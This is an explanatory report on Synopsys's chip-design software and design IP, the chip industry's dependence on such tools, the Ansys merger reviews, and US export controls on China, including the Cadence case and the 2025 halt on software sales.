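# Synopsys, chip-design software and US export controls on China

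## What Synopsys sells and why AI chip designers depend on it

Synopsys is an American company that sells software for designing computer chips and licenses ready-made pieces of circuitry to go inside them. The software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), turns a written description of what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can make, and checks the result along the way. Aart de Geus and colleagues from General Electric founded the company in 1986 to sell logic synthesis software, which automatically translates a description of a circuit's behaviour into a network of logic gates. Their Design Compiler, released a year later, was the first commercial logic synthesis tool, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Sassine Ghazi took over as chief executive in January 2024, and de Geus stayed on as executive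 chair. In the fiscal year that ended in October 2025, Synopsys had revenue of $7.05 billion and about 28,000 employees, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*.

Nearly every advanced chip, including those that run AI, is designed with tools from Synopsys or its two large competitors, Cadence Design Systems and Siemens EDA. The US government has used that dependence against China. It began with controls on particular buyers and on one transistor design, and in May 2025 it halted almost all sales of chip-design software to Chinese customers for 34 days. The effect of such controls depends on when designers use the tools in developing a chip and how customers get them.

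### One accelerator, from RTL to GDSII

AMD's MI455X, an AI accelerator launched in July 2026, has 320 billion transistors spread over 12 logic dies (separate pieces of silicon), which AMD combines in one package with stacks of fast memory. Synopsys (2026) announced that AMD had used its 3DIC Compiler to design the package. The tools described below for the other design steps are also Synopsys products, but AMD, like any large chip company, may use competitors' tools for some of those steps.

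Engineers first write RTL (register-transfer level) code, usually in SystemVerilog. This code specifies how data moves between the chip's small memory elements on each tick of the clock. Synopsys's VC SpyGlass scans it for mistakes without running it. Verification comes next and takes up to 70% of the project's effort, according to Wong and colleagues. The VCS simulator runs the design in software. The engineer defines which inputs are legal, the software generates millions of random cases within those limits, and a separate program compares the outputs with those of a reference model. VC Formal instead proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, but it runs out of capacity on large blocks with wide data paths. Synopsys also sells ZeBu emulators, which are physical machines that imitate the unbuilt chip fast enough to run real software. A flagship AI chip needs six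 to twelve months of continuous emulation, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026).

Once the RTL is stable, Design Compiler or the newer Fusion Compiler synthesizes it into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a catalogue of standard cells, which are small circuits pre-drawn for one manufacturing process at one foundry (a company, such as TSMC, that manufactures chips designed by others).

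Fusion Compiler then gives every cell a position on the die and draws the wires. It also lays out the network that carries the clock signal to all parts of the chip at nearly the same moment. *How a Chip Is Designed*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes each of these substeps as a loop in which the software generates a layout, checks it and generates another until the result is good enough. On a large chip, this takes dozens of iterations over two or three months.

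Timing is the check that most often forces engineers to rework a design. StarRC calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of the wires from their shapes, and PrimeTime uses those figures to add up the delay along each path a signal can take. The slowest path limits the chip's clock speed. If a signal needs 0.2 nanoseconds to get from one memory element to the next, the clock can run at no more than 5 GHz (1/(0.2 × 10⁻⁹) cycles per second), which leaves no margin for manufacturing variation. The design has to meet its timing target at each relevant combination of process variation, voltage and temperature. Kundojjala and colleagues count five to seven such combinations for a 28-nanometre chip and 20 to 30 or more at 3 nanometres.

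PrimePower estimates how much electricity the design will draw, and RedHawk-SC, which Synopsys acquired with the simulation company Ansys, checks whether the supply voltage drops when many transistors switch at once. Finally, IC Validator compares the layout with the netlist and with the foundry's design rules, more than 25,000 of them at 3 nanometres. The designer then sends the foundry a GDSII file, which describes every shape on every layer, and the foundry uses it to make its masks. Fixing an error after this point costs $50 million to $100 million at the leading edge and delays the product by six to twelve months. Designers therefore have a strong reason to stay with tools that have already produced working chips on the same process.

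### Foundry files and ready-made circuits

The later steps require data from the foundry. A process design kit (PDK) is the set of files that describes a manufacturing process for EDA tools, including how its transistors behave electrically, which layers exist and how close two wires may run. Each process has its own kit, so a layout for TSMC's 3-nanometre process can't be used at Samsung.

Foundries and EDA vendors write these kits together, starting about 24 months before production. The foundry also specifies which tools its customers must use for the final checks. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, reported that TSMC expanded its work with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens in September 2025 to certify its latest design workflows. Even excellent software from a newcomer could lack the files or foundry approval for the process its customer wants. Synopsys faces a similar limit, since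 TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a clean result from Calibre, a Siemens tool, before they accept a layout, regardless of the results from Synopsys's own tool, IC Validator.

Synopsys also licenses design IP, ready-made circuit blocks that designers can use instead of drawing their own. In most modern chips, only 20 to 30% of the RTL is new custom logic, according to Wong and colleagues; the rest comes from older in-house designs and licensed blocks. They give the example of a controller for the sixth generation of PCI Express, the standard link between a processor and the rest of a computer. Licensing one costs a fraction of what a company would spend on a dedicated team of designers and verification engineers to build it and prove that it complies with the specification.

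An AI accelerator needs several such blocks: interfaces to its stacked memory, links between its dies, and network ports that let thousands of accelerators work together. Synopsys sells them all, and design IP made up about a quarter of its revenue in fiscal 2025. These blocks also depend on the foundry process. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Synopsys had no IP ready for Intel's 18A process when early customers were choosing suppliers, and that Cadence won the designs.

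### Market shares, and why customers stay

TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) puts the 2024 shares of the EDA market at 31% for Synopsys, 30% for Cadence and 13% for Siemens, or 74% together. Kundojjala and colleagues put the three companies' combined share above 85% in 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Kundojjala and colleagues include revenue from design IP, emulation machines and simulation software as well as EDA tools, and count Ansys as part of Synopsys. On that basis, Synopsys took in $8 billion in calendar 2025, Cadence $5.3 billion and Siemens an estimated $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, against $18 billion for the EDA and IP industry. Dividing Synopsys's $8 billion by the industry's $18 billion gives a share of 44%, which is too high because many of Ansys's customers make aircraft or cars.

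Shares of the whole market also hide how concentrated the individual steps are. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate them as follows.

| Step | Leading tool | Share | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% | Cadence Genus |
| Timing checks | Synopsys PrimeTime | over 90% | – |
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS | 45–50% | Cadence Xcelium, 40–45% |
| Emulation | Cadence Palladium | 55–60% | Synopsys ZeBu, 35–40% |
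| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre | over 85% | Synopsys IC Validator |

In 2019 Synopsys told investors that it had "100% market share at 12nm and below", which seems to count every design that used any Synopsys tool. In 2022 Cadence reported that all of the top 20 semiconductor companies used its digital design software. These claims can both be true because big customers use tools from both companies.

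Chip designers can combine tools from several vendors more easily than they can leave one vendor entirely. The design steps run in sequence, so a team that replaces its synthesis tool has to redo placement, routing, timing and physical verification on the new output. Large customers buy multi-year agreements that bundle many tools, so they have little reason to try a competitor's version of a tool they have already paid for. Vendors keep more than 95% of customers for core tools each year, and over 99% for the tools used in final checks. Many evaluations of a rival product end when the incumbent offers a discount of 15 to 25%. An interviewee also told SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, that an existing EDA tool is hard to replace.

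Customers sometimes switch suppliers. Cadence gained 10 to 15 percentage points of market share in placement and routing between 2015 and 2020, and most large chip companies license at least two simulators. A designer who lost only Synopsys could switch to another supplier, though the conversion would be slow and expensive. Losing all three suppliers would be harder to overcome. The US government can cut off all three because Synopsys and Cadence are American and Siemens EDA, though it has a German parent, is the former Mentor Graphics of Oregon.

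### How the software reaches the customer

Synopsys usually delivers its software electronically. Most EDA licences let a number of users on a defined network run the tools, and the contracts restrict use to stated purposes and places. Customers also get frequent updates, a support website and access to application engineers.

Chip-design software vendors used to sell perpetual licences with optional yearly maintenance, and in bad years many customers skipped the maintenance and kept using the version they had. Between roughly 2005 and 2015, the vendors moved to fixed-term licences. The fee now includes updates, and a customer who stops paying loses access. In the quarter to January 2026, time-based products brought in about 40% of Synopsys' revenue, and maintenance and service brought in another 30%, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

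So a sales ban would affect customers in stages. New orders would stop at once. If the ban extended to updates and support, those would stop too, and teams moving to a new process would notice first, because a new PDK often needs a recent version of the tools. Software already installed could probably keep running until its licence term ended, which might be months or years away. Customers buy the right to use a block of design IP in a set number of designs, so a company could finish a chip it had already licensed the block for, but not use the block in its next one. Customers would keep the emulators they had bought, but these machines depend on annual software and maintenance contracts.

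### AI inside the tools

Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in March 2020. The name stands for design space optimisation. The design space is the set of choices an engineer makes when running synthesis and placement and routing, such as how tightly to pack the cells or how much power to use for extra speed. Engineers can't try every combination, because even twenty settings with three options each would give about 3.5 billion, and one trial on a large block can take many hours.

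DSO.ai uses reinforcement learning to choose settings for the design tools. It runs the tools with one combination of settings, scores the resulting layout on power, performance and area, and uses the score to pick the next combination. The RTL stays the same throughout, so the program only searches for a better way to build a given design. A search takes hundreds of runs, and each run uses the customer's licences. Kundojjala and colleagues say that AI features can multiply licence use on a project by three to five. They also say that Synopsys told investors in 2024 that contracts with AI features renew at about 20% more revenue.

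More recent products use language models as agents. Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys showcases NVIDIA collaboration* describes one for verification, in which a coordinating agent breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them to specialised agents and tools, and continues until the tests cover enough of the design. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build a model called GPT-Synopsys. According to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, an engineer will give agents a design goal, and the agents will run the Synopsys tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat. The engineer will then review their work. The report also says that OpenAI will license the tools to develop the model and that the two companies will share revenue.

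The arrangement still depends on Synopsys's tools. Even a model that is expert at running PrimeTime needs a copy of it, and the licence matters more if agents run the software far more often than people did.

### Heat, power and the purchase of Ansys

Makers of AI chips stack dies to shorten the distance that data has to travel, but stacking creates problems that ordinary EDA tools were not built for. A die in the middle of a stack can shed heat only through its neighbours. Hot transistors leak more current, which produces more heat, and the change in temperature alters the timing already checked in PrimeTime. Different materials also expand by different amounts when heated, which strains the joints between dies. An engineer who calculates temperature, power and timing one at a time, holding the others fixed, may get all three wrong.

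Ansys had long sold software for this kind of physics. Its RedHawk-SC Electrothermal simulates power delivery, temperature, mechanical stress and signal quality across a package with several dies. Other Ansys programs model how heat moves beyond the package into the cooling system, which traditional EDA tools do not. This matters for a data-centre processor that draws 700 watts. Synopsys completed its purchase of Ansys for about $35 billion in July 2025, after a long review by regulators, including China's. A year later, AMD was using physics analysis inside 3DIC Compiler for the MI455X. Synopsys was also demonstrating combined Synopsys and Ansys tools for multi-die chips at the industry's main design conference (Synopsys, 2026).

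Synopsys paid for Ansys partly to enter industries beyond chips. Semiconductor and other high-tech customers account for 31% of Ansys's business, aerospace for 22% and carmakers for 18%. Synopsys has also sold some of its own businesses, including a software-security business for $2.1 billion and an optical-design group that went to Keysight in October 2025. In May 2026 it was selling a processor-IP business to GlobalFoundries.

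Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI accelerators, bought a stake in Synopsys in December 2025. Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia And Synopsys Form Strategic Partnership In $2 Billion Deal* gives the terms as $2 billion of common stock at $414.79 a share, which comes to 4.8 million shares, or about 2.5% of the company. Synopsys agreed to adapt more of its programs, from chip design to electromagnetic analysis, to Nvidia's software libraries, according to the announcement carried by Design & Reuse. NAFEMS's copy, *NVIDIA and Synopsys Announce Strategic Partnership to Revolutionize Engineering and Design*, states that the partnership is not exclusive, so Nvidia can still work with Cadence and Siemens. Nvidia and Synopsys already cooperated on cuLitho, an Nvidia library that speeds up the calculation of mask patterns and works with Synopsys's mask software, Proteus.

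### The terms of US export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on exporting commercial technology with possible military uses. Sending software abroad over the internet counts as an export, just as shipping a machine does. Most exports don't need a licence. For those that do, the seller applies to BIS, which may grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

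Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the country, the buyer and the purpose. The seller looks up the product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a short code on the US control list. A code that starts with 3D, for example, means software in the electronics category. The seller also checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. For many of them, the requirement also covers ordinary products that other buyers in the same country can get without one.

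Both lists are public, and BIS changes them by publishing a rule. It can also require a company to get a licence for certain sales by writing to it directly, without publishing a rule. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations. BIS used such letters for the halt in May 2025.

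## Controls on named Chinese buyers and on gate-all-around chip design

Before the 2025 halt, BIS restricted chip-design software more narrowly. It added Chinese buyers to the Entity List, including a military university in 2015 and Huawei in 2019. In 2022 it also began requiring licences for software made for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors.

### Huawei and HiSilicon

Huawei sells phones, telecoms equipment and AI processors, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs the chips for them. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019, citing a US indictment that accused the company of violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation. It added 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 a year later, according to *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

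Synopsys (2022) later explained in a quarterly filing that it could no longer ship these companies any technology subject to US export rules, or support what they already had. Gizchina's *Huawei Kirin chip designer stops providing updates* (2019), which relied on reporting by Nikkei Asia, said that HiSilicon lost its software updates within weeks. According to ktm2day's *Huawei denied access to software updates by chip designer Synopsys*, Synopsys also stopped selling it new design IP, but HiSilicon could keep using the tools it had already installed. HiSilicon had few other suppliers, and CDRinfo's *Huawei Loses Access to Chip Design Updates from Synopsys* judged that neither Mentor Graphics (now Siemens EDA) nor Empyrean, a state-owned Chinese vendor, offered a complete alternative to Synopsys and Cadence.

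The loss was manageable for Synopsys. In May 2019, the company widened the range of its full-year forecast because of the listing (Synopsys, 2019), and it set its fiscal 2020 targets assuming no revenue from any company on the Entity List. By 2022, it expected no material effect on its business.

The 2019 listing covered what American companies sent to Huawei, but TSMC could usually deliver chips it had made in Taiwan without a US licence, even if HiSilicon had designed them with US software, because they were foreign products. In *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020), the US Department of Commerce complained that Huawei was still designing chips with US software and having them made in overseas foundries that used US equipment.

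BIS responded in May 2020 by extending US jurisdiction to foreign chip designs that Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced with certain US software or technology, and to foreign-made chips built to Huawei's specifications on certain US equipment. This covered both the layout file that HiSilicon sends to a foundry and the finished chip that the foundry sends back. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips already in production.

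Huawei could still buy standard chips that another company had designed. BIS blocked much of this trade in August 2020 by extending the rule to transactions in which Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or end user, and to foreign-made items that would go into Huawei's products. Synopsys also needed a licence to sell its tools to any buyer it knew would use them to design something for a listed Huawei company.

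Huawei's later phone chips suggest that the manufacturing restrictions hurt it more than the loss of software updates. HiSilicon had already finished designing the Kirin 985 and 990 when the updates stopped. In October 2020, 17 months after the listing, Huawei launched the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on its 5-nanometre process. Huawei's next flagship phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, did not appear until August 2023. SMIC, China's largest foundry, made it on a 7-nanometre process, a generation behind the one TSMC had used three years earlier. HiSilicon could evidently still design an advanced chip, but Huawei has not disclosed whether it used older American software, unlicensed copies, Chinese products (including Huawei's own) or a mixture.

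A named buyer may also get around the rules by having another company place the order. The Commerce Department has investigated TSMC over a chip it made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) reports that two unnamed people told Reuters the chip matched one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. A foundry receives a layout from whoever places the order, and nothing in the layout shows who will end up with the chips. If the two people are right, the 2020 rules covered this chip, but TSMC would have had to find out who it was really for.

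### The investigation of Synopsys

In December 2021 Synopsys disclosed that BIS had sent it a subpoena about "transactions with certain Chinese entities". In April 2022 Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2022), that investigators were looking into allegations that Synopsys, working with affiliates in China, had given HiSilicon chip designs and software for chips that SMIC would produce. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Electronics360's *Synopsys under investigation for allegedly supplying software to Chinese vendors* (2022) noted that it was unclear which tools these were.

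Synopsys declined to add to its December disclosure, in which it said it was complying with all regulations. In its filing for the quarter to April 2022, it repeated that it believed it was "in full compliance" and said it was working with BIS to answer what were by then multiple subpoenas. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in a statement, *McCaul Responds to Report Alleging U.S. Company Gave Critical Tech*, that if the transfers had happened, either companies were deliberately breaking the law or BIS's policies were full of loopholes.

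More than four years later, the allegations remain unproven. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Synopsys (2026) still disclosed the subpoenas but gave no outcome. The passage about them no longer includes the sentence on full compliance, but companies often revise such language, so the omission isn't evidence of a violation. BIS said in 2022 that it makes any enforcement action public once an investigation ends. It doesn't necessarily announce when it drops a case, so outsiders can't tell whether this one is still open.

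### Cadence and the National University of Defense Technology

The Cadence case is much better documented because the company admitted what happened. The charges concern only Cadence's conduct and are not evidence about Synopsys.

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) reports to China's Central Military Commission. BIS added it to the Entity List in February 2015 for using American processors in its TianHe supercomputers, which the US government believed were used for nuclear weapons work. From then on, Cadence needed a licence to sell the university anything subject to US export rules.

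But Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had another name for NUDT. Since 2002 it had sold to a "Central South CAD Center", or CSCC, which its database placed at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. That address does not exist, but NUDT's campus includes 54 Deya Road. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) quotes an email from May 2015, three months after the listing, in which an employee told colleagues to be careful about what they called the customer because "the subject [was] too sensitive." According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the employee was then Cadence's head of sales in China and advised colleagues to write CSCC in English and use the university's name only in Chinese characters.

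BIS did not add "Central South CAD Center" to the Entity List as an alias until June 2022, so an earlier search for that name would have found nothing. But staff who dealt with the customer had other evidence of its link to NUDT. Cadence China's 2016 letters inviting CSCC engineers to training in Israel identified them as members of NUDT. Sales staff sent documents to university email addresses. In May 2020 engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate, and a technician described one site as a "military based campus".

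Some warning signs reached managers outside China. A vice-president for the Asia-Pacific region told a colleague in 2016 that CSCC made chips for the TianHe supercomputer, and later approved two of the sales. In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague could find nothing in Chinese. The finance executive who had asked about CSCC suggested relying on its payment history instead, and Cadence China exported another $15.6 million of goods to the company.

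The 56 unlicensed transactions between 2015 and 2020 break down as follows.

| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Hardware and related software, lent | 22 | $9.9 million |
| Design IP | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Software, sold | 17 | $2.6 million |

Sales and loans of hardware made up about 70% of the $45.3 million. They should have been the easiest part to catch, because someone had to visit the site to deliver, install and repair the machines. Software sold on its own, which a customer can download without a site visit, made up less than 6%.

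Cadence's lawyers in the US noticed the connection in September 2020, when they tightened their checks after the rules on military users changed. They froze the CSCC account, but Cadence agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared personnel with CSCC. One employee described the two as "the same customer". Cadence moved software and design IP to Phytium between November 2020 and February 2021. It stopped doing business with Phytium at the end of March, before moving any hardware, and BIS listed Phytium about a week later.

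Those transfers added two violations to the 56. Three more came from Cadence's download system, which let Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron obtain software after BIS had listed them. Cadence had withheld the licence keys for most of those downloads, so the companies could not unlock that software.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of about $72 million and forfeit $45 million, and BIS set a civil penalty of $95.3 million. After credits, the total was a little over $140 million, about three times the value of the exports. Cadence also accepted probation and must conduct two internal audits of its export compliance, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028. Prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperating, because it had not reported the violations itself and had been slow to hand over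 messages and arrange interviews with staff in China.

*United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, the US Department of Justice's criminal charge, alleges that some employees in China hid the real customer from the company's compliance staff. It also notes that staff involved in the sales earned commissions. The compliance staff needed the addresses, invitation letters and service records that other departments already held, and they needed to get them from people who didn't stand to lose money if a sale fell through. Better list-checking software would not have solved that problem. Cadence asked CSCC in January 2019 for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but a customer that exists to disguise the buyer has good reason to sign such a letter even if it is false.

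These checks also slow legitimate business. Synopsys reported in its July 2026 filing that enhanced screening requirements had made sales to certain customers take longer.

### Software for gate-all-around transistors

A control on a type of software avoids the problem of aliases because it applies to every buyer in China. BIS imposed such a control in August 2022 with *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, had agreed in December 2021 to control design software for gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs).

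A transistor's gate switches the current through a channel on and off. In a FinFET, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a GAAFET, the gate surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage and lets engineers make the transistor smaller. BIS described the design as key to reaching 3 nanometres and below, and expected the resulting chips to be useful in defence and communications satellites.

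The new entry on the control list, ECCN 3D006, took effect on 14 October 2022. It begins with a condition that all controlled software has to meet: the software must be "specially designed" for developing integrated circuits with a GAAFET structure. The software must then also fall under at least one of two branches:

- (a) it is "specially designed" for taking a design from RTL to GDSII, or an equivalent standard; or
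- (b) it is "specially designed" for the optimisation of power or timing rules.

Branch (a) describes what a tool like Synopsys's Fusion Compiler does. Branch (b) could cover more specialised tools that help engineers meet power or timing targets. A simulator that only tests the logic, before anyone has chosen a transistor, seems to fall under neither. Software that meets the full definition needs a licence for export to China. BIS specified that the control applies whether a vendor sends the tool and the foundry's PDK together or separately.

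The term "specially designed" is hard to apply here because vendors don't generally write one layout program for FinFETs and another for GAAFETs. They add support for new processes to the program they already sell, and the customer loads the PDK for the process it wants. BIS acknowledged in the rule that software tools differ by their capabilities rather than by the type of chip, and that the requirement "can be difficult to ascertain in specific ECAD software", partly because proprietary information may be involved. It asked the industry which features were particularly suited to GAAFET circuits, and suggested placement and routing, timing, power and heat as possible areas. So BIS wrote the control before settling which features would bring a program under it. It gave companies 30 days to comment and delayed the entry by 60 days.

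In May 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, which was not on the Entity List, released the XRING O1, a processor that TSMC manufactures on a 3-nanometre process. That process uses FinFETs, so the chip has no GAAFET structure. A team designing such a chip needs current synthesis, layout and timing tools and TSMC's PDK for the process. Software designed only for that work is outside 3D006, even if it takes a design from RTL to GDSII, because 3D006 covers only software designed for chips with a GAAFET structure.

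If the team moved the same processor to a gate-all-around process, such as the one Samsung uses at 3 nanometres, it could keep much of the RTL, which describes logic rather than transistors. It would need a new PDK and new standard cells, and would have to redo the layout and timing checks. If its layout tool had functions developed for GAAFETs, the tool would probably meet both the opening condition and branch (a), and the vendor would need a licence to supply it in China. If the vendor argued that the tool was a general one that also accepted a GAAFET kit, the need for a licence would depend on the distinction that BIS had found hard to draw.

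Chinese companies could therefore legally avoid the control by staying with FinFETs. At TSMC this was only a small disadvantage, since its most advanced process in volume production when Xiaomi launched its chip still used them. The disadvantage grows at 2 nanometres, where TSMC switches to gate-all-around transistors, because designers who stay with FinFETs can't use its newest process.

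## The 2025 halt on sales to China and the Ansys merger review

In May 2025 BIS wrote to the three big vendors, extending its controls to tools for FinFET chips. Synopsys was then waiting for China's merger regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), to approve its purchase of Ansys, so it soon needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments.

### From the first letters to the withdrawal

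Cadence received its letter on 23 May, according to a company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*. Siemens also dated the new controls to 23 May, according to Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China*, a commentary from an engineering-software consultancy. On Synopsys's quarterly earnings call on 28 May, an investor asked about press reports of the letters, and Ghazi said the company had not received one. Synopsys discussed its forecasts for the rest of the year as usual.

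Synopsys received its letter from BIS the next day. Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had informed it of "new export restrictions related to China", and suspended its forecasts for the quarter and the full year. Cadence did not change its forecasts. Synopsys shares fell more than 10% over two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025), but only 1.6% on the day the company confirmed the letter, because investors had mostly reacted to the press reports already.

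On 30 May Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders. In the internal letter, Synopsys said it was acting on its "initial interpretation" of the restrictions and that the halt would last until it received clarification, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025). The halt applied to every customer in China, including employees at global companies' Chinese sites, and to Chinese military users anywhere.

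BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. Synopsys (2025) said the withdrawal took effect immediately and that the company was working to restore access. Cadence made a similar announcement, and Siemens confirmed that it too had heard from BIS, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). The restrictions had applied to Synopsys for 34 days and to Cadence for 40.

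### A licence requirement sent by letter

Cadence said its letter required a licence to export, re-export or transfer within China any EDA software and technology classified under ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991. The requirement applied whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. Items with codes ending in 991 are among the least sensitive on the control list, and sellers can normally send them to civilian customers in China without a licence. The letter therefore covered the everyday tools that the 2022 rule on gate-all-around design had not restricted.

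The reference to transfers within China mattered because vendors' Chinese subsidiaries might otherwise have passed on software already in the country. The restriction also depended mainly on location, so an American or European company with a design team in Shanghai lost access for that team, even though nobody suspected the company of working for the Chinese military.

BIS justified the 2025 requirement by saying that these shipments posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion in China, and it applied that finding to every buyer in the country. It had used almost the same words in a November 2021 letter to Cadence, under a provision that lets it tell a company that a transaction needs a licence because of a military risk. That letter, which the US Department of Justice describes in its case against Cadence, concerned only one customer, the "Central South CAD Center", which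 BIS had a specific reason to distrust because it acted as a front for the National University of Defense Technology.

*BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, calls the approach new because "is informed" letters had traditionally named particular entities, whereas these treated China itself as the diversion risk. It also mentions a precedent from a month earlier, when BIS used a letter to stop Nvidia from exporting its H20 processor to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The EDA letters were broader, covering whole categories of software from the companies that supply most of the market.

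BIS can impose restrictions quickly by letter and cancel them just as easily. Unlike the 2022 rule on gate-all-around software, the 2025 letters took effect on receipt, and outsiders know their wording only because Cadence described it to investors. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a smaller American vendor without one could legally have kept selling the same kind of tool.

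### What stopped and what kept running

Synopsys stopped new sales, deliveries and support in China, and disabled its Chinese customers' access to SolvNetPlus, its online support portal. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis advised that updates, patches and other services were prohibited, but that software already installed on a customer's own machines in China was unaffected.

The halt was the most immediate problem for customers whose licences were due for renewal, and a longer halt would have affected more of them. If every customer had a three-year licence and the end dates were spread evenly, about 3% of licences would expire in 34 days, and a third in a year. The halt ended long before it could show what happens to a Chinese design industry whose licences have run out.

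Some of the disruption may also have come from the vendors' caution. Synopsys stopped selling "products and services" in general. The two codes in Cadence's letter cover software and technology, while emulators are hardware and would normally carry other codes. Synopsys did not give the codes when it announced its own letter, so it is unclear whether BIS had ordered everything that Synopsys stopped. A company that BIS was already investigating over sales to China had good reason to interpret the letter broadly.

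### Rare earths and the talks in Geneva and London

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, cars and weapons. In April 2025, during an exchange of tariffs with the United States, it began to require export licences for several of them. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, and American officials expected rare earth exports to resume. When Chinese approvals came slowly, the US government considered this a breach of the spirit of the agreement, according to *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), a note from Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy. The note describes the halt on software sales as the American response.

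The two sides met again in London in June for talks that were supposed to settle the dispute, but the halt stayed in place for about three more weeks. Trivium thought the halt looked like a negotiating tactic, because a lasting ban would have been so disruptive. Kirkland & Ellis also connected the letters to the negotiations over rare earths. While the halt was still in force, it said the government might retract the letters if relations improved.

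Neither firm quotes an official who admits to this motive, but the circumstances support it. BIS wrote to the vendors within two weeks of the Geneva agreement. Reuters reported that the government had told a broad range of companies, including suppliers of chemicals for making semiconductors, to stop shipping goods to China, and had revoked some existing licences. Separate investigations of military use would be unlikely to reach the same conclusion about all these products in the same week. Schnitger Corporation asked on 30 May whether the halt was a bargaining tool, so this interpretation did not rely on hindsight.

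The military concern was real, since Cadence had sold to a military university. But Chinese military buyers were no easier to identify on 2 July than on 23 May. If diversion had been the main reason for the halt, one might expect BIS to have replaced it with a narrower rule, such as requiring licences for customers with signs of military links. Instead, BIS withdrew the whole requirement at once. Most likely, the military risk gave BIS the legal authority to act, and the dispute over rare earths determined when it imposed and withdrew the requirement.

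### The European, British and American reviews

Synopsys announced on 16 January 2024 that it would buy Ansys for about $35 billion in cash and shares, mainly to combine chip design with the simulation of heat, power and mechanical stress. Most of the two companies' products complemented each other. Regulators examined whether the merger would reduce competition where both companies sold the same sort of tool, and whether the merged company might use its strength in one product to push customers into buying another.

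The European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) all found the first kind of harm in the same three markets. Two were for software that simulates light: optics software for large objects such as car headlights, and photonics software for light at the scale of nanometres, for example in a digital camera's sensor. The third was for software that estimates a chip's power consumption from its RTL, before synthesis. Schnitger Corporation's *US FTC weighs in on Synopsys + Ansys, enters public comment period* (2025) reports that, according to the FTC's complaint, the two companies had a combined 70% share of this third market.

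The remedy was also the same. Synopsys would sell its Optical Solutions Group, whose programs include Code V, LightTools and RSoft, and Ansys would sell PowerArtist, its RTL power tool. Keysight Technologies, an American maker of electronic test equipment, would buy both. Synopsys had signed the optical sale in September 2024, before any of the three authorities had ruled. Ansys signed the sale of PowerArtist on 21 December, a day after the CMA announced its concerns, according to the CMA's *Decision that undertakings might be accepted* (2025).

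The European Commission approved the takeover on 10 January 2025, after a first-stage review of 35 working days. Synopsys could not complete the purchase until the Commission also approved the buyer of the divested businesses. According to the European Commission's *Commission approves Synopsys' acquisition of Ansys subject to conditions*, its staff also assessed whether the merged company could bundle its products, or make its EDA tools work badly with other companies' tools and design IP. The Commission required no remedy for either practice.

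The CMA's *Anticipated Acquisition by Synopsys of Ansys* (2024) concluded that the merged company would lose more than it gained by such behaviour. Chip designers choose the program they consider best for each step, so they value tools that work together, and many said they would switch if Synopsys made this harder. The CMA gave weight to the views of the two companies' largest customers, most of whom did not expect a problem. On 5 March 2025, it accepted the sales to Keysight and did not open an in-depth investigation.

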